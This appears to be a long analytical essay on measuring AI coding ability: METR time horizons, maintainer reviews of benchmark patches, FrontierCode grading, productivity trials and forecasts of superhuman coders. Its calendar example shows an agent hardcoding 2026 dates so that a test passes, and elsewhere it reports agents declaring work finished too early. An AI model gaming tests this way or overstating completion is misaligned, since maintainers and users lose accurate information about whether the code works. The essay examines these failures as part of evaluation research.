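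The attempt at one of the benchmark's largest targets lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Most coding benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 per task, which is too little to test whether an agent can work for this long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%. Every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but progress had been fast. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), thought the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

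Some of these results could come from memory, because the targets are open-source programs and the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and had failed on others they seemed to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memory may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

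The larger difficulty is that few software projects start with a finished copy of the product. Somebody usually has to decide what each command should do, but in MirrorCode the AI can get the answer from the original program in a fraction of a second. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's time horizons, includes a reply from METR's side conceding that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative than the tasks in the existing set.

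### Why easily checked tasks are different

MirrorCode involves weeks or months of human work, while the best measured horizon on METR's own tasks is 27 hours. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed an explanation for such differences before either result came out. It separates software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify from all other tasks. Greenblatt guessed that the best public models of March 2026 already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easy-to-verify tasks that need few new ideas. He estimated that this was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, having previously expected about 4 times.

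When work is easy to check, developers can use the checks to train the model, and the finished agent can use them to find and fix its own mistakes, for days if necessary. A bad early decision rarely ruins the project because a test will probably expose it later.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and that any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, its chance of getting through 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. An agent that repaired nearly all its mistakes could work almost indefinitely, which is why Greenblatt expects horizons on such tasks to grow faster and faster.

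On many other tasks, a researcher can check the result but the agent can't easily do so while it works. For example, a hidden scoring program gives developers a signal to train on, but the agent doesn't find out that it has gone wrong until it is too late. Some tasks, such as choosing a research topic, can't be checked quickly by anyone. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the agent can't check its own work, and that the further drop when nobody can check it quickly is much smaller. If he is right, people can considerably extend what an agent can do by giving it a good way to test its own work.

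Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from his own experiments. He set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and estimates that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One result came close to a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. He spent one to two hours writing guidance beforehand, and at times had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. On a research task that called for good ideas, the agents made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. He withheld the names of the projects, so others can't check these estimates.

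### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can grade well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

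The same article quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That doesn't quite fit the statement that none of the designs was useful, but it suggests that the models are improving. Their rate of improvement is harder to establish, because a program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, whereas an expert has to read each test design and may disagree with a colleague about it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to determine.

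METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year. In June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects that last several weeks.

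In September, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on conceptual argument and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes it up. METR (2026) also reported that that model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at verifiable tasks than the earlier Fable 5.1. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model efficiently, where the agent can measure the effect of every change it tries.

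### What happens on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes figures on the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents during their normal work, which were not designed as a test. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the type of work, as the gap between training-run checks and inference code showed. Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint, since Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

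The overall figure looks low compared with METR's chart. With a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, an AI should succeed on about 91% of two-hour tasks and 84% of four-hour ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading. He compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents at OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

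Naam is comparing real data with an estimate. METR hadn't measured all the models he needed, so he inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. His 26.7 hours is easy to confuse with METR's 27 hours, which was measured at 50% success. On the illustrative slope, METR's figure would correspond to about 5.4 hours at 80% success. Using that figure reduces OpenAI's ratio from 133 to about 27 and Google's from 177 to about 36, which are still very large.

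METR and OpenAI also count human time differently. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would need, while OpenAI presumably uses the time needed by someone who knows its code, since the tasks come from its own researchers. If newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would take 10 to 72 hours by METR's measure. The curve would then predict success on between 30% and 70% of them, and the actual 46% is well within that range. The ratio comes from a small number of METR's own issues and may not hold at OpenAI. But when Kwa and colleagues tested agents on those issues, the results agreed with the agents' measured horizons if task length was based on the contractors' times, but not if it was based on the maintainers' times.

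Some of the gap is probably due to how the work is scored. A program scores METR's standard tasks, but there is often no such program for work that an employee delegates. METR notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR also made sure that at least one person had completed each task in its original set, whereas a researcher may unknowingly ask for something impossible.

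Impossible tasks shorten an AI's time horizon much more at 80% success than at 50%. Suppose 15% of the tasks given to the AI with the 27-hour horizon are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon drops from 5.4 hours to about 1.1, while its 50% horizon drops only from 27 hours to 18. Much of the gap that Naam found at 80% could therefore come from flawed requests that a person couldn't complete either.

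Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A fixed difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain that slower growth. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's own figures on longer tasks suggest faster growth. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. Neither calculation settles the question, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

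Naam has a much better case against the way people use the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly objects that people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce, although the tasks behind it are unrealistic. METR itself warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Anyone who reads "27 hours" as three or four days of a typical programmer's job is overestimating what current agents can do unaided.

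### What still stops agents

Missing context is the best-documented limit. Kwa and colleagues define context as what experienced employees know that isn't in the task description. A maintainer who has seen similar bugs can guess the cause of a new one, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Skilled contractors without that knowledge were many times slower than maintainers, so missing context slows people too. An agent can read a repository faster than a contractor, but it can't find decisions there that nobody wrote down. Part of the remedy is therefore for somebody to write ordinary documentation.

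Unclear goals also measurably affect how well agents perform. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to delay their progress rather than stop it. Companies can also avoid the problem by making the goals clearer. In September, OpenAI announced in its earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

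Slow feedback alone is a less convincing explanation. It clearly matters in some research. Greenblatt notes that verifying a change to a full-scale training run requires expensive experiments, and his agents wasted a lot of time waiting for results. But OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs, which can be slow, and badly at inference code, which is quicker to test. An agent monitoring a run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong, while a local test of inference code may miss damage that a change causes elsewhere in the system.

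AI agents' weak judgment of their own work may be the hardest limit to remove, because long projects depend on self-checking. Greenblatt's agents often accepted poor results as good, or declared the work finished before trying any serious improvements. Making them far more thorough partly compensated for this, but also led to a lot of low-value work. He thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general ability, perhaps because developers can't easily train it with automatic rewards. The shortfall extends beyond programming. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

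Making up for this may take little human time. Many of the mistakes Greenblatt saw were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project. He expects large gains if a person spends 15 minutes advising the agent for each day it works, or about five hours over a three-week project. Premise 2 would still be false of the result, even if the person wrote none of it.

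## Whether AI code meets a professional's standard

AI won its programming contests by writing code that a machine could score. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a pull request applies a wider standard, because other people will have to read, secure and repair the code for years. The argument's first premise is that AI will write *better* code than people, but code can pass every test without being better by the maintainer's standard.

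Take the calendar program that shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. Suppose it stores a weekly 9:00 meeting in London as 9:00 in universal time. That is correct in January, but 9:00 universal time is 10:00 in London once summer time begins. A test creates the meeting in January and checks that the calendar still shows it at 9:00 on 6 April 2026. An agent adds these lines to the function that displays times:

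```python
if date(2026, 3, 29) <= t.date() < date(2026, 10, 25):
    t = t - timedelta(hours=1)
```

The patch passes the test, but a maintainer would reject it. It works only in 2026, because the clocks change on different dates in other years. It also breaks meetings that were correct before. Delhi has no summer time, so a meeting that follows Delhi's clock now appears an hour early for seven months. If a separate function for email reminders has the same bug, the patch doesn't fix those reminders.

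More tests would catch those three errors, but the maintainer's other objections are harder to test for. The patch doesn't fit the project, which probably already has a function for time zones. Someone who reads it in two years will have to work out why those dates are there before repairing it. If the agent also reformatted the whole file, the reviewer has to find two important lines among hundreds of needless changes. Security isn't an issue in this patch, but tests often miss security flaws too, because they mostly use ordinary input, while an attacker might type a database command into a field meant for a name.

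Test scores can therefore overstate the quality of AI code, because the tests may be too weak to catch real errors and they don't cover everything maintainers want.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI programming. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a subset of the older SWE-bench benchmark, with tasks that people had checked for reliability. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real issue that open-source developers had already fixed. As Epoch AI explains, a program runs two sets of tests on the model's patch, which must pass both. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests failed before the original fix, while the "Pass-to-Pass" tests already passed.

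In the calendar example, the April test is Fail-to-Pass, and a test that January meetings appear at the right time is Pass-to-Pass. The bad patch passes both. It would have failed a Pass-to-Pass test of a summer meeting in Delhi if somebody had already written one.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

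The other reason was contamination. Models had seen test material in training, so they could pass by recalling a fix instead of working it out. The Decoder reports that three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the original fixes.

Tests that reject correct patches make a model look worse than it is, and memorised answers make it look better. Once the best models had solved most of the sound problems, a gain of a few points could come from better programming or better recall of the answers. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The benchmark still scores patches by running tests.

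### What maintainers did with patches that passed

To find out how much the tests miss, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

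The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the human baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches would be merged for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

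Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had a merge rate only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

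The comparison put AI at an important disadvantage because each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Other conditions favored AI. METR removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The tasks were also small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average.

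The acceptance rate for human patches was also low, even though the maintainers judged them to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. Many of the rejections must therefore have been over fairly small matters on which reviewers differ, so a patch that one maintainer rejects may satisfy another.

METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

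### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades a patch

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that reflects maintainers' judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer more from the code. The grading uses automated tests and written criteria to cover correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, unnecessary changes, style and the project's conventions.

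Some criteria are "blockers", faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch whatever its other merits. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Invented criteria for the calendar bug could look like this:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every year and time zone | Yes | 4 |
| Email reminders fixed too | Yes | 2 |
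| Uses the project's time-zone function | No | 2 |
| Adds a test that would catch the bug | No | 1 |
| Changes nothing unrelated | No | 1 |

The patch with the fixed dates scores zero. One that meets every criterion except the last scores 9 out of 10.

The October 2026 version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements an agent could work out without being told. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

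In Cognition's own results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Other models dropped much further. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and about 17 points behind on the new version, so the models differ more on large, loosely specified changes than the earlier scores suggested.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The score is an average, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Rejected patches count as zero, and accepted ones may get less than full marks. For example, if 60% of patches cleared every blocker and averaged 82% of the available marks, the score would be about 49%. No patch can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of the model's attempts must have cleared every blocker.

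By this measure, the best public model produces a patch with no disqualifying fault at least about half the time, on demanding tasks and without reviewer feedback. The other attempts could still be useful, since a patch that fixes the display but omits the reminders scores zero, the same as one that does nothing.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than ordinary human work meets. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle errors in those originals. One automated check found a security hole in a project's real code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some human patches that maintainers accepted would therefore lose marks too, so the gap between 49.1% and 100% doesn't measure the gap between AI and a typical professional.

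### How AI code differs from human code

Another approach is to measure the code itself. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. One function in each pair came from an open-source project, and a language model wrote the other from the human function's docstring, a short description of what the function does. The models were from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

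The AI functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones and about half the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function by starting at one and adding one for each condition or loop. Their Halstead volume was between a third and a half of the human figure. This measure multiplies the number of symbols in a function by the base-2 logarithm of the number of *different* symbols. A function with 100 symbols, 32 of them different, has a volume of 100 × 5, or 500. One with 50 symbols, 16 of them different, has a volume of 50 × 4, or 200, which is 40% as much. Shorter functions almost automatically get lower values on both measures, and Improta and colleagues found that complexity measures carried little information once they controlled for size.

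Part of the difference in length may come from the experiment's design. A human function might contain ten lines added after an unusual file crashed the program. If the docstring doesn't mention such files, a model given only the docstring has no reason to handle them. The study in effect compares a first draft written from a brief description with code that people may have revised for years.

Improta and colleagues also looked for likely defects with static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. Human code had more of the problems typical of old, heavily revised projects, while AI code had more of the simple, repetitive kind, such as parameters that a function never uses. In Python and Java, AI code had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and can easily make dangerous errors,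 human code had more of the high-severity warnings.

The three model families in the main comparison are not the best now available, so Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks. Its code had defects in about two thirds of the tasks and triggered security warnings in about one third. Many of the warnings involved injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command. These rates would overstate the problem in everyday code, because the tasks came from a set chosen for being especially prone to such problems, and a static analysis warning doesn't always indicate a real fault. But the result shows that these weaknesses had not disappeared by 2026.

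Code in actual use is harder to study because most of it isn't labeled as human-written or AI-generated. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then used rules, a language model and manual checks to discard false matches. This left 19,816 AI-generated files. They matched each with two human-written files from the same repository and in the same language, 36,467 in total. Their measures include complexity, duplicated code, security problems and how often developers later had to change or undo the work.

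This design avoids a weakness of the docstring comparison, since real developers asked for the code and used it. But Mao and colleagues matched files to within 20% in length where they could, so their sample can't show whether AI writes shorter files. They also checked samples by hand and found that 12% to 15% of the files labelled as AI-generated were mislabelled, which would make any real difference look smaller. The sample also leaves out developers who use AI without saying so, who may edit its code more or less than those who disclose it.

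A difference between AI and human code is a fault only if it would cause someone a problem even when nobody knew who wrote the code. An injection vulnerability is a fault no matter who wrote it. Code that is half the usual length is worse if the missing lines checked for bad input, but better if they did nothing. An unused parameter is usually clutter, though sometimes another part of the program requires it.

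Style is the clearest example of a difference that isn't necessarily a fault. Improta and colleagues measured "naturalness", or how easily a statistical model can predict the next piece of code, and found that AI code clustered together, apart from human code. Unlike complexity, naturalness still separated the two after they controlled for size. A predictable style can even be pleasant to read. These models' code therefore differed from human code in more than its faults, contrary to the argument's third premise, and fixing every bug would not necessarily remove the other differences.

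### What changes when people work with AI

Most professional code now comes from people and AI together, and METR has tried to measure what AI contributes. In its first randomised trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% *longer*. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

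METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

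Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data alone don't prove that AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still says they suggest a material speedup, mainly because the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

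Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two longer tasks out of a trial because they might have to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems affected the tasks that remained. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so their hours were hard to count. Others said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so any time saved might have come from doing worse work, or any extra time from doing better work.

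Time saved is also different from value gained. METR separates AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work. A programmer who finishes an old ten-hour job in five hours is twice as fast at it. The same programmer might now spend five hours on charts that would have taken 50 by hand, which is ten times as fast, but nobody would have paid for those 50 hours. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey reported that the value of their work had changed by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the change was so large.

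Output figures need the same care. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to *Notas de investigación*, a list of METR's research notes, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have given individual researchers more than a twofold gain. That is far less than the eightfold rise in code, partly because people write more code when it becomes easier to produce.

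*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoids some of these problems. All participants had to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design meant that participants couldn't hold back a favourite task and didn't have to give up AI. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also tested only a single task with an easily measured goal.

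None of these productivity figures measures what AI can do alone. Suppose a job takes a developer two hours and 40 minutes by hand. With AI, the code is ready in ten minutes, and the developer spends three hours checking and changing it. The trial would record a 19% slowdown, whether the AI's code was perfect and the checking unnecessary, or the code was useless and the developer rewrote all of it. The pilot's 1.8 is ambiguous in the same way, because participants could use the better model to do more of the work or to get better advice while doing it themselves. The maintainer reviews and FrontierCode come closer to measuring AI alone, since the agent writes the whole patch, but they leave out the discussion with a reviewer that most professional code goes through before it is final.

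## Forecasts of when AI will surpass human programmers

AI agents already beat the best contestants at programming puzzles, but on difficult changes to real projects, up to half of even the best model's patches have a fault that would lead a maintainer to reject them. Forecasts of when AI will surpass human programmers outright range from 2027 to mid-century or later. Much of that disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

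### Milestones and their definitions

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, turned on a milestone called the Superhuman Coder. An AI company reaches it when 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, now mostly uses Automated Coder, which drops those numbers. This table lists the main milestones in rough order of difficulty:

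| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman Coder | AI does all of the company's coding tasks, with 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
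| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

The Automated Coder milestone comes closest to the claim that AI will write better code than people, but it doesn't make programmers useless. Suppose a company's engineers and AI together produce 100 units of working software a week, while the AI alone would produce 60 and the engineers alone 30. The AI is an Automated Coder because the company would keep it over the engineers if it had to choose, yet dismissing the engineers would reduce output by 40%. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call research taste.

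The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. It means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers took part, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of it by 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

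The same survey also asked about individual tasks, some of them far easier than any milestone in the table. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch without help. A journalist could therefore use this one survey to report that AI experts expect AI to overtake programmers in 2028, 2047 or 2116.

### Extrapolating time horizons

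One way to forecast is to take a measure that has grown steadily, assume that it will keep growing at the same rate, and work out when it will reach a target. Forecasters of coding usually choose METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The waiting time is then:

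months = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, which puts that in early September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon. Reaching that takes 6.2 doublings, or a little over 22 months, which puts it around the end of September 2028.

The next table shows how much these answers depend on the growth rate and the required success rate. METR found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025. The last row starts from an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours.

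| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| One year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon today were 12 hours, every date in the 3.6-month column would move back by only about four months.

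The calculation assumes that growth continues at a constant rate and that the work people care about resembles METR's tasks. Its hardest assumption to defend is that reaching a particular horizon amounts to surpassing programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, at first required an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). At 3.6 months per doubling, that change alone brings the date almost six months closer.

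The growth rate may not stay constant either. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before. If each took 10% less, the 8.5 doublings in the last row would take about 21 months instead of 31, and the horizon would become infinite after three years, because the doubling times (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... months) add up to 36 months. The forecast can therefore depend more on a modest assumption about acceleration than on METR's measurements.

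Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Growth hadn't slowed by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

The measurements are noisy, as the experience of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, shows. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the comparison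 is imperfect because METR used a new and harder set of tasks.

### Extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer it to the time horizon because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. A tool that doesn't speed engineers up has an uplift of 1, so subtracting one leaves only the speed that AI adds.

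In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive 21 months later, in May 2028.

Each of those inputs is open to dispute. METR's second randomised trial, which probably understated AI's help, suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. A starting uplift of 1.2 would lengthen the wait from 21 months to 33. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a shorter wait. Average uplift in them rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which, taken literally, is a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened that doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest survey followed a model that was well above Anthropic's usual trend.

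People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Kokotajlo answers that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much. If employees always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. To distort the growth rate, the bias would have to be growing, which is possible if enthusiasm inside the company is growing too.

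Kwa (2026) instead inferred uplift from output, using the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. The estimate was above 2 in every standard economic model Kwa tried, but it assumes that code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. Others at METR disagree with the estimate.

### Asking experts

Surveys and panels can account for things that trend lines leave out, such as regulation or a shortage of chips, but a median date doesn't include the reasoning behind it. The median in the 2023 survey of thousands of researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 median from the year before, and the two dates alone don't show why the forecast changed.

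FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast for AI 2027, gave reasons for its median of 2033 for the Superhuman Coder. FutureSearch (2025) says this is about three times as long as the other forecasters on the project expected to wait. In one of the project's methods, forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for what the benchmark left out, including large codebases, work without quick feedback, and cost. If each of these takes longer than expected, the delays add up to years. In a later defence of its view, FutureSearch quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who answered "Actually making it work" when asked in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were.

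Some of FutureSearch's concerns have proved valid. Agents still do much worse on loosely specified changes to large projects than in contests. But they improved much faster during 2026 than a forecast of 2033 would suggest, and by the end of the year, the people who had expected the Superhuman Coder soonest were again moving their estimates earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

AI 2027 forecast the Superhuman Coder for March 2027. The date came from a single scenario its authors considered likely, though some of them expected it to take longer. Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, had a median forecast of 2030, and the project's model gave December 2028.

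In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old calculations and moved full automation of coding three to five years later. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. Since then, the median dates for an Automated Coder have come closer again:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
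|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

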